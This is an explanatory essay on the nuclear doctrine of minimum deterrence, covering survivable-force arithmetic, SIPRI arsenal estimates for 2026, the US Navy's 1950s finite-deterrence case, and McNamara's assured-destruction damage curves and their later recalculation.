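# Minimum deterrence: how much survivable retaliatory force is enough

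## What a nuclear force must do to deter a first strike

Minimum deterrence is the doctrine that a state can prevent a nuclear attack on itself with a small nuclear force, as long as enough of it would survive the attack to strike back. Its supporters argue that a modest number of warheads landing on an opponent's cities would do more harm to the opponent than any attack could justify, and that additional weapons add mostly expense and danger. Critics doubt that a small force would survive, or that the threat of retaliation would deter every opponent.

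Governments have built nuclear arsenals of very different sizes. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that Russia has about 4,400 usable warheads and North Korea about 60.

Strategists use "first strike" narrowly, to mean an attack intended to destroy the opponent's retaliatory forces before the opponent can use them. A state that fires a single warhead at an enemy fleet while losing a war has used nuclear weapons first, but it has not attempted a first strike. A second strike is retaliation by whatever forces survive a first strike. The survivable force is the part of an arsenal that its owner can expect to have left for a second strike.

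Counterforce attacks target an opponent's weapons and command posts, while countervalue attacks target its cities and economy. A first strike has to be counterforce because its purpose is to disarm. A small second strike normally threatens countervalue targets because cities don't move and their number hardly changes. Much of the case for small arsenals is that an attacker who wants to disarm an opponent needs more warheads each time the opponent builds another silo, while a defender who threatens cities needs to deliver about as many as before.

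### Punishment and denial

A state can deter an attack in two ways. Deterrence by denial persuades the opponent that the attack would fail, or would succeed only with battlefield losses it will not accept. Deterrence by punishment threatens terrible harm afterwards, even if the attack succeeds. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching notes on nuclear strategy, traces the distinction to the political scientist Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Minimum deterrence relies on punishment, but it also needs a little denial, because the defender must keep the attacker from destroying its means of retaliation, for example by hiding its submarines.

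An early example of a deterrent that could not survive an opening attack comes from the Second World War. In 1940 and 1941 the United States moved bombers to Clark Field in the Philippines and much of its fleet to Pearl Harbor, hoping to deter Japan. Crews parked the bombers wing tip to wing tip so that they could take off quickly. Japan attacked the bombers on the ground and the fleet in harbor. The Nuclear Policy 101 notes call the parked bombers an enticement. That is hard to prove, since Japan wanted the oil of the Dutch East Indies and had reason to fight the United States anyway, but the forces did not prevent the attack.

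After Hiroshima, many of the scientists who had built the bomb thought that two nuclear powers would be like two machine gunners in a small room, where whoever fired first would win. Bernard Brodie, then an analyst at Yale, disagreed in 1946. He argued that an aggressor that feared retaliation would see that even a certain victory was not worth having, so the first task of American security policy was "to guarantee to ourselves in case of attack the possibility of retaliation in kind". His argument depends on enough of the force surviving an attack to retaliate. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, a report on Strategic Air Command's bombers by RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, called a vulnerable bomber force "an urgent invitation" to attack.

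### The condition for deterrence

A simple inequality captures the reasoning. A threat of retaliation deters an attack when

**p × D > G**

where *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that retaliation arrives, *D* is the cost the attacker puts on that retaliation, and *G* is what the attacker expects to gain by attacking. In words, the attacker holds back when the harm it expects, discounted for the chance that the harm never comes, exceeds the prize. Coleman (2018), in *Deterrence*, gives the everyday version, in which one party influences another by threatening consequences that outweigh gains.

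Dividing both sides by *D* shows that *p* must exceed *G*/*D*. If an attacker values its prize at 10 units and puts the loss of its major cities at 200, retaliation needs a better than 5 per cent chance of arriving to deter it. If the attacker puts the loss at 50, the chance must exceed 20 per cent. A more dreadful punishment can therefore deter even if it is less certain. Brodie made a similar point in *The Anatomy of Deterrence* (1959), where he described the American premise that no result of a total war could justify the losses. A large chance of catastrophe was enough for the premise to hold, even without certainty.

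All three terms depend on the attacker's judgment. The defender can build submarines and harden silos, but it cannot set *p*, and it may misjudge *D* badly if, for example, the other side's leaders value their own survival above that of their population. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, warned against one version of this mistake in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958): "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his." Western writers took comfort from the many unknowns in any nuclear attack, but some of those unknowns were only Western ignorance about Soviet forces.

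The inequality simplifies all three of its terms, and the simplifications matter a good deal.

*G* is the gain relative to not attacking, so it grows when not attacking looks dangerous. Suppose the leaders of the attacker with a prize of 10 and cities worth 200 come to believe that waiting carries a 30 per cent chance of losing those cities to an enemy attack. If striking first would remove that danger, *G* rises from 10 to 70 (10 plus 30 per cent of 200), and the chance of retaliation needed to deter the strike rises from 5 to 35 per cent. The same arsenal can therefore deter comfortably in peacetime but fail in a crisis.

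*D* also stands for a range of outcomes, since three warheads might get through, or three hundred. A fuller version would multiply the damage from each possible scale of retaliation by its probability and add up the results. *p* combines uncertainty about whether any weapons will survive with uncertainty about whether the victim's leaders will order their use once deterrence has failed. More submarines reduce the first uncertainty much more than the second.

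How large each term is, and who does the estimating, are the questions on which arguments about minimum deterrence turn.

### From owned warheads to delivered ones

The attacker has to fear delivered warheads, meaning those that survive, launch, work, get through defences and reach their targets. The number of warheads a state owns therefore affects the inequality only indirectly.

Wohlstetter built his essay on the gap between the force a country has and the force that would survive an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten bombers with hydrogen bombs. Rovere assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter put the bombers at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything short of being inside the crater, and estimated that each had about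 a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it. The example is deliberately lopsided, with a thousand missiles for every bomber, but it shows that a force can look terrifying on paper and still be unable to retaliate after a first strike.

He then listed six hurdles a force must clear to retaliate. It must operate safely and affordably for years in peacetime, and it must survive the attack. Someone must then decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons must reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy the target despite shelters or evacuation. An opponent can study all six and concentrate on the one the force is least able to clear.

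The Defense Post (2024) judges that Wohlstetter's alarm about American forces was soon out of date, because from 1960 the United States deployed Minuteman missiles and submarine-launched Polaris missiles that could survive a Soviet attack. That judgment does not undermine his method of counting, because the new missiles strengthened deterrence by meeting his requirement that forces survive.

US Strategic Command, which plans American nuclear operations, still counts in much the same way. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) sets out the formula from a 2020 instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The probability that a warhead arrives is the product of the probabilities that it survives until launch, works as designed and penetrates defences, with a small correction for the chance that it hits terrain on the way.

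Because losses compound from stage to stage, a state must own many more warheads than it wants to deliver. Suppose it wants to deliver 100. If half of its force survives the first strike, 80 per cent of the survivors work, and 90 per cent of those get through defences, it delivers 36 per cent of its force (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) and must own about 278 warheads (100 ÷ 0.36).

Of the terms in this calculation, the survival rate varies most. The state would need 155 warheads if 90 per cent of its force survived, but 1,389 if only 10 per cent did. A government can therefore deliver the same number by building more weapons or by protecting the ones it has. In its introduction to a reprint of Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Air & Space Forces Magazine agreed that deterrence depends on "what we would have left" and concluded that American strength had to be overwhelming. Advocates of minimum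 deterrence start from the same premise but spend the money on concealment.

Hayes notes that the official calculation leaves out the chance that crews receive a valid launch order and carry it out, which Strategic Command measures separately. In his illustration, a missile that works 90 per cent of the time, with a crew that has an 85 per cent chance of receiving and executing the order, has an effective reliability of 76.5 per cent. Applying the same 85 per cent to the example above raises the number of warheads from 278 to 327. Even this adjustment is too simple according to a 1987 argument by Ashton Carter, which Hayes cites. Carter argued that wartime communications cannot have a single probability because links would fail and recover from minute to minute during the attack.

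A force of 278 warheads would also leave 100 survivors only on average, and would fall short of that about half the time. If each warhead's fate were independent of the others, about 320 would give the state a better than 95 per cent chance of having at least 100 left. But their fates are often linked. A submarine carrying 40 warheads survives or sinks with all of them. If its odds of survival were even, the expected number of surviving warheads would be 20, but the attacker would face either 40 or none. The average is therefore a rather poor guide to the attacker's risk when a state has only one submarine at sea.

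Survival also depends on the attacking weapons. The National Academies' *The Sensitivity of Strike Results to Preattack Planning Factors* describes an attack by the chance that a target survives one weapon aimed at it, which depends on the weapon's reliability and destructive effect and on the defences. If that chance is 20 per cent, one warhead aimed at each of 100 silos leaves about 20 missiles intact. A second warhead at each silo leaves about four, if its success is independent of the first's. The attacker needs fewer missiles if each carries several separately aimed warheads, and Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile can threaten up to ten silos. They add that leaders who expect to lose their best weapons this way may feel pressure to launch them early in a crisis.

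### The nine arsenals

SIPRI's estimates for January 2026 separate several of these quantities. The stockpile is every warhead available for use, including those in storage. Deployed warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Stored warheads need preparation before use, such as fitting components and loading the warheads on to launchers. The table omits retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

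| State | Stockpile | Deployed | Assigned to submarines (share of stockpile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Russia (largest)** | **4,400** | 1,796 | 928 (21%) |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 1,895 (51%) |
| China | 620 | 34 | 72 (12%) |
| France | 290 | 280 | 240 (83%) |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 120 (53%) |
| India | 190 | 12 | 12 (6%) |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | none |
| Israel | 90 | none | 10 (11%) |
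| **North Korea (smallest)** | **60** | none | none |
| Total | 9,745 | 4,012 | |

The largest stockpile is about 73 times the smallest. The submarine column includes warheads that are allotted to submarine missiles but not on patrol. About 970 of the 1,895 American warheads are aboard submarines, and some of those submarines are in port. Of Britain's 120, about 40 are at sea at any moment. Israel's ten are a guess about cruise missiles that the country has never acknowledged.

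The size of a state's stockpile is a poor guide to what it could fire after a surprise attack. France has deployed nearly all of its warheads. China has more than twice as many but may have deployed only 34, keeping most of the rest apart from their launchers. China could load many more during a few weeks of rising tension, so its survivable force depends heavily on how much warning it gets. About 1,800 of Russia's warheads are shorter-range weapons in storage.

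The estimates are uncertain. New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their long-range forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. A month later, the head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, 200 more than SIPRI's figure. SIPRI thinks North Korea may have enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads, but knows of no public evidence that it has a working warhead for its intercontinental missiles. Applying the 36 per cent from the worked example to 60 warheads would give North Korea about 22 delivered warheads, but its real share could well be much lower.

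## The argument for minimum deterrence

Some states have small nuclear arsenals because they cannot afford or make larger ones. In the late 1950s, the US Navy argued that the United States should choose to have a small arsenal. William Burr's *How Much is Enough?* (2009) traces that argument through declassified papers he edited for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

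### The Navy's finite deterrence

The main American nuclear force at the time was the bomber fleet of the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, which planned to destroy Soviet bases on a vast scale. In January 1957 Admiral Ruthven Libby, a deputy to the Navy's chief, warned that forces on fixed bases gave the Soviet Union a military reason to attack American territory. He wanted to move the retaliatory weapons to sea.

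That December a planning group under Rear Admiral Roy Johnson turned the idea into a rule about how much to build. Deterrence, the group wrote, rested on the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". It estimated that ten delivered weapons would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred, so each of the first ten would cause about three times as many as each of the next ninety, presumably because planners would aim them at the largest cities. The group also expected the Soviet Union to eventually protect its own weapons from surprise attack. Neither side would then gain by firing first, resulting in a "stable stalemate".

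Commander Paul Backus coined the name "finite deterrence" in a prize-winning essay in early 1959, and Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Navy's chief, was using it by March. "Finite" referred to the list of targets, which Burke limited to the Soviet government, the Communist Party's control apparatus and the country's main industries. He thought about 40 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each would be enough, alongside limited numbers of bombers and land-based missiles. By 1960 the Navy's estimate was about 45 submarines, since some would always be in port or in transit.

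Burke also feared that vulnerable missiles would lead to "a war which would not otherwise occur", because a president who expected to lose them in the first half hour would have to decide whether to launch on a warning that might be false. With submarines at sea, a president could wait, retaliate gradually and bargain between strikes. Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, made a similar proposal in January 1959. Both he and the Navy wanted to spend the savings on conventional forces for wars that a nuclear threat would not prevent.

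In early 1960 President Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, heard that the Polaris fleet could hit 232 targets, enough to ruin the whole Soviet Union. He asked the Pentagon why the country then needed its other missiles, its bombers and its overseas bases. The reply, he said, was that this was someone else's problem. The Navy's figures left a margin for losses, because 45 submarines would carry 720 missiles, or about three for each target.

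The Air Force had the most to lose from minimum deterrence. Lieutenant General David Burchinal, its deputy director of plans, told the Air War College in January 1961 that finite deterrence was "part of a strategy … not a whole strategy". He believed that Soviet leaders feared losing their nuclear forces more than losing their cities, and that the United States would invite attacks on its allies if it could only retaliate against cities. By then Strategic Air Command had won control of target planning, and the first joint war plan aimed more than 3,200 weapons at over a thousand targets.

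Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense that month, might have supported minimum deterrence. A briefing on the submarine force impressed him, but a RAND briefing on counterforce a few days later impressed him more. In September 1961 he advised President Kennedy to reject "minimum deterrence", arguing that it could not destroy the Soviet weapons held back for later attacks and would not protect allies. Burr calls this something of a straw man. Burke had not asked for a submarine-only force, and the Navy proposed to protect allies by paying for more troops.

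McNamara nevertheless approved 41 Polaris submarines, almost exactly Burke's number, and later 1,000 Minuteman missiles as well. The Navy got its fleet but did not win the argument that it was enough. In 1986 McNamara wrote that five hundred warheads or fewer would be enough.

The doctrine's defeat in 1961 is weak evidence against it, since politicians of both parties were then competing to close a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. But the Navy was not neutral either, and one of Burke's admirals worried that a late version of the plan would look "parochial" because it aimed to let the Navy do the whole job. The dispute continues, and the National Security Archive's *How Much is Enough?* (2021), an update of Burr's collection, likens the Navy's case to the one that critics now make against new American land-based missiles.

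### Three doctrines that resemble it

Suppose Soviet-backed troops without nuclear weapons invade a small American partner in Asia. Under massive retaliation, the declared policy of the Eisenhower years, the United States threatens general nuclear war in response. Rowen (1960), in *National Security and the American Economy in the 1960's*, a study paper for Congress, doubted that such a threat would have much effect outside a region as vital as Europe. A government that relies on minimum deterrence makes no nuclear threat against such an invasion and has to send troops or accept the loss.

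Minimum deterrence requires less retaliatory force than assured destruction. Suppose a state has absorbed a first strike and can still deliver 50 warheads, which would wreck the attacker's ten largest cities but leave most of its people and factories untouched. American planners of the mid-1960s would have judged this force too small, because they wanted to be able to destroy set shares of Soviet population and industry. A supporter of minimum deterrence would consider it sufficient unless the attacker's leaders had a goal they thought was worth losing ten cities for. Cimbala and Korb (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, place minimum deterrence between assured destruction and the abolition of nuclear weapons, and associate it with hundreds of deployed warheads where assured destruction takes thousands.

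Minimum deterrence is harder to distinguish from assured retaliation. A state has assured retaliation if it has a handful of missiles so well hidden that one or two would almost certainly get through, perhaps to a medium-sized city and perhaps to a naval base. It has minimum deterrence only if the attacker would consider that damage greater than the gain from attacking. In the inequality *p* × *D* > *G*, a government that relies on assured retaliation tries to raise *p*, the chance that retaliation arrives, and leaves the damage *D* unspecified. Minimum deterrence requires *D* to be large enough to outweigh the attacker's gain, *G*. Against a very cautious opponent, there is no practical difference between the two.

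### The premises

Half a century after Burke, the doctrine found supporters inside the Air Force. Forsyth, Saltzman and Schaub, who wrote *Minimum Deterrence and its Critics* (2010), were two professors at Air Force colleges and a serving colonel. They base the doctrine on three assumptions, the first three items in the list below. The fourth is a premise from their discussion of force design, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

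1. Leaders want their states to survive, if only because they want a state to rule.
2. Nuclear danger makes such leaders cautious.
3. Extra weapons soon add little to that caution.
4. A small force can be built so that enough of it survives a first strike.
5. Therefore a small force is enough to prevent a nuclear attack.

### Do all leaders put survival first?

Keith Payne is president of the National Institute for Public Policy, a research group that favours a larger and more varied American arsenal. He objects to judging what deters by comparing the number of survivable weapons with a chosen set of targets. People can use this method to estimate what the weapons would destroy, but not whether the opponent's leaders care about those targets more than about honour, ideology or their own hold on power.

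Japan is the hardest case for minimum deterrence. In 1941 its leaders knew how much stronger the American economy was. Admiral Yamamoto, the fleet commander, expected six to twelve months of victories and had no confidence in what came after. Japan attacked anyway, because its leaders thought giving up their conquests in China was worse than a war they would probably lose. In August 1945, after two atomic bombs, the war minister, Korechika Anami, still wanted to fight.

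These cases are weaker evidence against the argument than they look. Japan's leaders in 1941 did not face the prompt destruction of their cities. They hoped the Americans would tire of a long war and settle, so they gave little weight to the harm Japan might suffer. In 1945 Anami lost the debate, and Japan surrendered within a week of the second bomb. The Soviet Union had entered the war against Japan in the same few days, however, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of the bombing. The record supports the view that most leaders will not knowingly sacrifice their country for some gain, but some might, and others might not see the danger clearly.

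Payne's objection also affects how large the force must be. If an opponent most values its army, its missiles and its leaders' bunkers, a force designed to burn cities threatens the wrong targets, and the right ones are more numerous and much harder to destroy. Burke, confident that he knew what the Soviet leaders valued, said in 1960 that American forces could deter "even the maddest Russian" because the leadership had worked too hard to industrialize the country to risk its ruin. A year later, Burchinal was just as confident of the opposite. Both were judging from outside, and the size of the force each wanted depended on that judgment.

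### Caution when waiting looks dangerous

A leader who wants to survive may still attack if waiting seems more dangerous. This is the central point of Wohlstetter and Rowen's critique of minimum deterrence in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), written at RAND. They took ten million Soviet dead, roughly a quarter of the inhabitants of the 135 largest Soviet cities, as the sort of damage its supporters had in mind. The Soviet Union had lost more than twice as many people in the Second World War and had recovered. They argued that deterrence depends on how the risk of attacking compares with the risk of waiting. In a bad enough crisis, Soviet leaders might weigh ten million dead from American retaliation against perhaps 150 million dead if the Americans struck first.

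Wohlstetter and Rowen's figures imply that the threat of ten million deaths would no longer deter a Soviet first strike if the chance of an American attack were above one in fifteen. This assumes that retaliation is certain, that striking first would remove the danger of an American attack altogether, and that Soviet leaders count only their own dead. Striking first would then kill ten million Soviets, while the expected deaths from waiting would be 150 million multiplied by the chance of an American attack. If retaliation would kill 75 million, that chance would have to exceed one in two. Wohlstetter and Rowen concluded that the United States had to be able to promise deaths many times ten million and an economic setback lasting at least a generation.

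The Navy replied, with good reason, that Soviet fear of an American first strike depended on what the Americans built. A few dozen submarines aimed at cities could not disarm the Soviet Union, so its leaders would have much less reason to expect an attack. In January 1961, Rear Admiral George Miller warned that, conversely, hair-trigger readiness and vulnerable bases might make an uneasy enemy attack first. Wohlstetter and Rowen partly conceded this. They wanted weapons and defences that would limit American deaths if war came. They admitted that such preparations make war somewhat more likely, because an opponent that can no longer threaten serious harm has to wonder whether it is about to be attacked, but they judged the added danger tolerable.

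The Navy's reply addresses attacks motivated by fear of an American first strike. It applies less to the other cases on Wohlstetter and Rowen's list, such as a Soviet leadership facing catastrophic defeat in a regional war or a revolt in Eastern Europe that it expects the West to join. In those cases, the danger of waiting has little to do with the number of American missiles.

### How soon extra weapons stop adding

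Forsyth and colleagues put the theoretical minimum at two weapons, one that the attacker might destroy and one that it knows it cannot. In practice they would want several. Their best evidence is that American officials worry a great deal when a state such as North Korea or Iran moves towards a bomb, which they would not do if a handful of weapons in hostile hands made no difference to what the United States could do.

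The premise contains two claims. The first is that damage levels off as warheads multiply, because a country has only so many large cities. Johnson's group had already estimated this effect. The second, about psychology, is that fear levels off with the damage. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig disputes this. Cimbala and Korb report his argument that a state with a nuclear advantage becomes more willing to run risks in a confrontation, which would mean that the weaker side tends to back down even though it could retaliate. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann answer that states rarely behave as if superiority helps them coerce anyone. Both sides cite statistics and case studies, and Cimbala and Korb do not settle the matter.

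Minimum deterrence can still be defended if Kroenig is right. His claim concerns who gets their way in a crisis, whereas minimum deterrence is meant to prevent a nuclear attack on one's own territory. A state that wants only this can tolerate some disadvantage in bargaining, but a state that has promised to defend thirty others may not be able to. Forsyth and colleagues are less troubled by this than most. They answer "Thank goodness" to the objection that a small force would stop the United States from extending its protection to allies, arguing that alliances tend to spread wars and make them larger.

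### Keeping a small force alive

Even an opponent as cautious as the doctrine assumes has little to fear from a force it can destroy. Wohlstetter and Rowen complained that most discussions of "overkill" were based on the number of weapons a country owned rather than the number that would survive an attack.

Burke's answer was to hide the weapons in the ocean. Wohlstetter and Rowen replied that mobility "does not end the game". An enemy might track a submarine, or find it when it fired its first missile and sink it before it fired the rest. Defences might shoot down missiles that arrived one at a time, and people might walk out of the cities. A small force makes all this easier, because the enemy can concentrate on a few vessels.

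This proved too pessimistic a forecast for American submarines. Burke told the Senate in July 1961 that Polaris "could not be detected" and that he knew of no research likely to change that. He overstated what anyone could know, but Wohlstetter and Rowen themselves called Polaris extremely promising. They judged a weapon by whether countering it would cost the enemy more than it could afford, and Polaris passed that test because the enemy would have had to hunt several dozen submarines across an ocean.

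Wohlstetter and Rowen's worry about command has held up better. The people who decide to retaliate, and the links that carry their orders, cannot all be moved to sea. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted hardened and mobile command posts and protected communications, and they concluded that these needs ruled out the savings that minimum deterrence promised. A command system that can survive an attack costs almost as much for a small force as for a large one, so a force a tenth of the size costs much more than a tenth as much. Submarines ease the problem because they can still retaliate if an order takes two days to arrive, but someone must survive to give the order.

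Modern calculations suggest that a force of a few hundred warheads can survive if its owner spreads it out. Cimbala and Korb modelled a cap of 500 deployed long-range warheads on each side. If both sides' forces were on heightened alert and rode out an attack before replying, the United States could still retaliate with more than 300 warheads and Russia with more than 200. These results depend on a period of warning and on a mix of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles that a poorer state could not afford. Forsyth and colleagues simply assume that half of a force survives a surprise attack, although only 96 of the weapons in their 311-weapon design would be at sea at any time.

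### Threatening cities

The doctrine also faces a moral objection, because a government that adopts it prepares to kill very large numbers of civilians. Burr notes that the Geneva Conventions prohibit targeting civilian populations. Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted to embarrass the admirals on this point with older Navy statements condemning the "inhuman and indiscriminate" bombing of cities, but his assistant could not find any.

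Burke acknowledged that his target list would "mean killing a lot of people", but he wrote that the Air Force's plan would kill far more, because large bombs that burst at ground level on airfields and missile sites throw up fallout that drifts for great distances. The American war plan also included cities. These are strong reasons to prefer the Navy's plan to the Air Force's, but they do not show that either was permissible.

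The threat of retaliation works only if the opponent believes it, and the surest way to be believed is to train crews who will obey the order. It is hard to see how a government could do that and still claim to be bluffing. This is a problem for a more ambitious defence of the threat, which is that it exists to prevent the killing and that nobody expects to carry it out.

Under controlled retaliation, the victim of an attack would strike some targets and hold back from others, so that the attacker still had cities to lose and a reason to stop. This would reduce the killing without removing the threat. Backus had used "controlled retaliation" in the title of his essay, and Wohlstetter and Rowen, who rejected most of the doctrine, thought this part of it was sound and neglected. Robert Norris, Hans Kristensen and Ivan Oelrich went further in a 2009 proposal that Burr describes. They would aim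 very low-yield weapons at power plants, oil refineries and transport centres instead of at people. Far fewer people would die at once, though many might die later without electricity or fuel. The attacker's leaders might also find this loss easier to accept than the loss of their cities, in which case retaliation would have to be more certain to deter them.

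## How much damage counts as unacceptable

Minimum deterrence works only if the threatened retaliation would cause what strategists call unacceptable damage, meaning harm that outweighs, in the attacker's own view, anything the attack could gain. The term does not specify an amount. Robert McNamara's Pentagon set one in the 1960s, and later estimates tend either to adopt his figures or to dispute them.

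### Choosing the figures

McNamara admitted in a memorandum to the president that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union. He thought it reasonable to assume that killing a quarter of its population, about 55 million people, and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry would end its existence as a national society. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, dates this passage to November 1962. *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation* (McNamara, 1964), which takes its title from the same passage, is a memorandum to President Johnson.

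McNamara would have needed to know what Soviet leaders hoped to gain by attacking in order to find the least damage that would deter them. He could do without that knowledge if retaliation would destroy their society, because nothing they won would then be of use to them. In the inequality *p* × *D* > *G*, he made the damage *D* so large that he could ignore the gain *G*. Far less damage could be enough to deter. His reasoning still fails in the crisis that worried Wohlstetter and Rowen, where waiting looks as dangerous as attacking.

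The Pentagon settled on a slightly lower standard of 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, described it in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) as a judgment by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. Although their office could not measure Soviet fear, it could calculate how quickly extra warheads would stop adding to the damage.

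### Where the curve bends

According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on their book, Enthoven and Smith estimated that 100 delivered one-megaton warheads would kill about 37 million people, or 15 per cent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred warheads would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. McKinzie and colleagues reprint another version of the estimates, which McNamara used in public and which starts from lower figures. The last column below shows the additional deaths per additional warhead.

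| Delivered one-megaton warheads | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of population if the Soviets built shelters nationwide | Share of industry | Added deaths per 100 added warheads (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 7% | 50% | 25 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 13% | 65% | 21 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 21% | 74% | 11 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 31% | 77% | 6.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 36% | 79% | 3.8 |
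| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 39% | 80% | 2.3 |

Deaths level off as fewer large cities remain to be hit. McNamara said that beyond about 850 warheads, the United States would be attacking towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Industry is more concentrated than population, so industrial damage levels off sooner. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads raises the share of industry destroyed by only three percentage points.

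McNamara's curve became famous for its "knee", the point of diminishing returns, at 400 equivalent megatons. Planners use equivalent megatons to compare warheads of different sizes. A warhead's equivalent megatonnage is its yield in megatons raised to the power of two-thirds, which is roughly proportional to the area its blast flattens. A 100-kiloton warhead counts as about 0.22 equivalent megatons, so a one-megaton warhead does about 4.6 times as much damage with ten times the yield. Four hundred equivalent megatons could therefore mean 400 warheads of one megaton or about 1,860 of 100 kilotons, so a threshold stated as a number of warheads means little without their yield.

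Interpolating from the table, killing 20 to 25 per cent of the population would take roughly 220 to 330 one-megaton warheads. The first 100 would already destroy half of Soviet industry, so the population figure determines the size of the force. The standard is close to the bend in the population column, where each added warhead begins to kill markedly fewer people. But the bend is gentle, and a planner could reasonably have drawn the line at 200 warheads or at 800. The number also depends on what the other side builds. If the Soviet Union had given its people fallout shelters, the same standard would have required about 375 to 560 warheads.

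The shape of the curve depends on Soviet geography and the physics of blast. It helps a defence secretary with a budget see where extra warheads become poor value, but it doesn't show what losses Soviet leaders would accept. If they would have called off an attack to save ten cities, deterrence needed far fewer warheads than the number at the bend.

### What the standard was for

William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's main aides, said frankly that the figures came from the need to limit the size of the force. In June 1962 McNamara had announced in a speech at Ann Arbor that American forces would, as far as possible, attack Soviet weapons and spare Soviet cities. Strategic Air Command then asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara kept asking Kaufmann what the ceiling was, and a standard based on cities provided one.

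Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) quotes Kaufmann calling McNamara's doctrine "a device to try to fend off the Air Force" and "a white lie". The magazine belongs to an association that supports the Air Force and is unsympathetic to the doctrine, but Kaufmann worked for McNamara and had little reason to belittle a policy he had helped to make.

The number of missiles has a similar history. In *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), Michael Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, who was national security adviser when McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Bundy wrote that McNamara chose "a number that Congress would find acceptably large" and could not have shown it to be strategically necessary. The Air Force's proposals ranged from 2,400 to 10,000. An official comment, since published by the State Department, justified an earlier plan for 1,200 Minutemen by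 the need to destroy "a sufficient fraction" of Soviet industry and population. A planner could use a standard that vague to justify a force of almost any size.

Assured destruction seems to have worked as a limit on spending. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a Joint Chiefs of Staff digest of McNamara's statements, shows that funding for strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion in fiscal year 1962 to $5.1 billion in fiscal year 1967. Over the same period, the whole defence budget rose from $44.9 billion to $61.4 billion. The Vietnam War may explain part of the shift, as the digest acknowledges.

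The assured destruction standard did little to limit the arsenal. McNamara's staff wanted bombers, land-based missiles and submarines each to be able to deliver 400 equivalent megatons, which tripled the requirement. In 1967 he said that 400 delivered weapons would be sufficient and that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. He also left the 1962 war plan in force when he adopted assured destruction. A history of the period in Air & Space Forces Magazine puts the share of that plan's weapons aimed at cities and industry at only 18 per cent.

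The standard also kept changing. According to Krepon, it first required killing 25 to 30 per cent of the population and destroying two-thirds of industry, and McNamara later lowered it. In his 1967 speech, McNamara said 400 weapons would kill over a third of the population and destroy half of industry, but his table gives 28 per cent and 74 per cent. By the 1979 fiscal year, the Pentagon required the ability to destroy at least 200 major Soviet cities and no longer put percentages first. None of these revisions appears to have been based on new findings about what Soviet leaders would tolerate.

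Measuring unacceptable damage only by deaths has odd consequences. In 1979 Science Applications, a Pentagon contractor, studied how to kill 60 million of the Soviet Union's 246 million people if the Soviets evacuated their cities first. Soviet plans called for moving people beyond a ring about 15 kilometres wide around each city. The analysts concluded that American forces would have to locate the evacuees and aim at them, possibly with warheads meant for industry. By this standard, an attack that destroyed every Soviet city but spared the people would count as a failure, even though it would be a catastrophe for the Soviet government.

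### The 2001 recalculation

McKinzie and colleagues repeated McNamara's exercise with the warheads and populations of the late 1990s. They simulated two attacks on Russian cities. One used 192 warheads of 475 kilotons from a single Trident submarine, with eight warheads on each of its 24 missiles. The other used 150 Minuteman missiles, each with one 300-kiloton warhead. They aimed at the points with the most people living within four kilometres and kept these points at least eight kilometres apart. Warheads from the same submarine missile had to land within 200 kilometres of one another, so the submarine attack left out large but isolated cities such as Murmansk.

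The estimated number of deaths depended heavily on how the researchers modelled a nuclear explosion. If everyone was inside reinforced concrete buildings, an assumption they considered highly conservative, the submarine killed 17.6 million people and the Minuteman missiles killed 9.4 million. With a blast model from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the figures were 34.9 million and 31.5 million. With Theodore Postol's model, in which fires merge and burn whole districts, they were 54.3 million and 56.2 million.

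Russia had about 152 million people. Under the concrete assumption, the two attacks kill 12 and 6 per cent of the population, well short of McNamara's standard. Under the blast model they kill 23 and 21 per cent, just enough to meet it, and under the fire model they far exceed it. The same 150 warheads kill six times as many people under one model as under another, and this uncertainty is separate from the question of how many deaths would deter.

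The researchers then asked how many 475-kiloton warheads it would take to threaten a quarter of the population of various countries. They assumed the fire model, drew circles nine kilometres in radius around the most crowded places, and counted everyone inside.

| Country | A quarter of the population (millions) | 475-kiloton warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 320 | 368 |
| All NATO members in 1999 | 189 | 300 |
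| United States | 65 | 124 |
| Russia | 38 | 51 |
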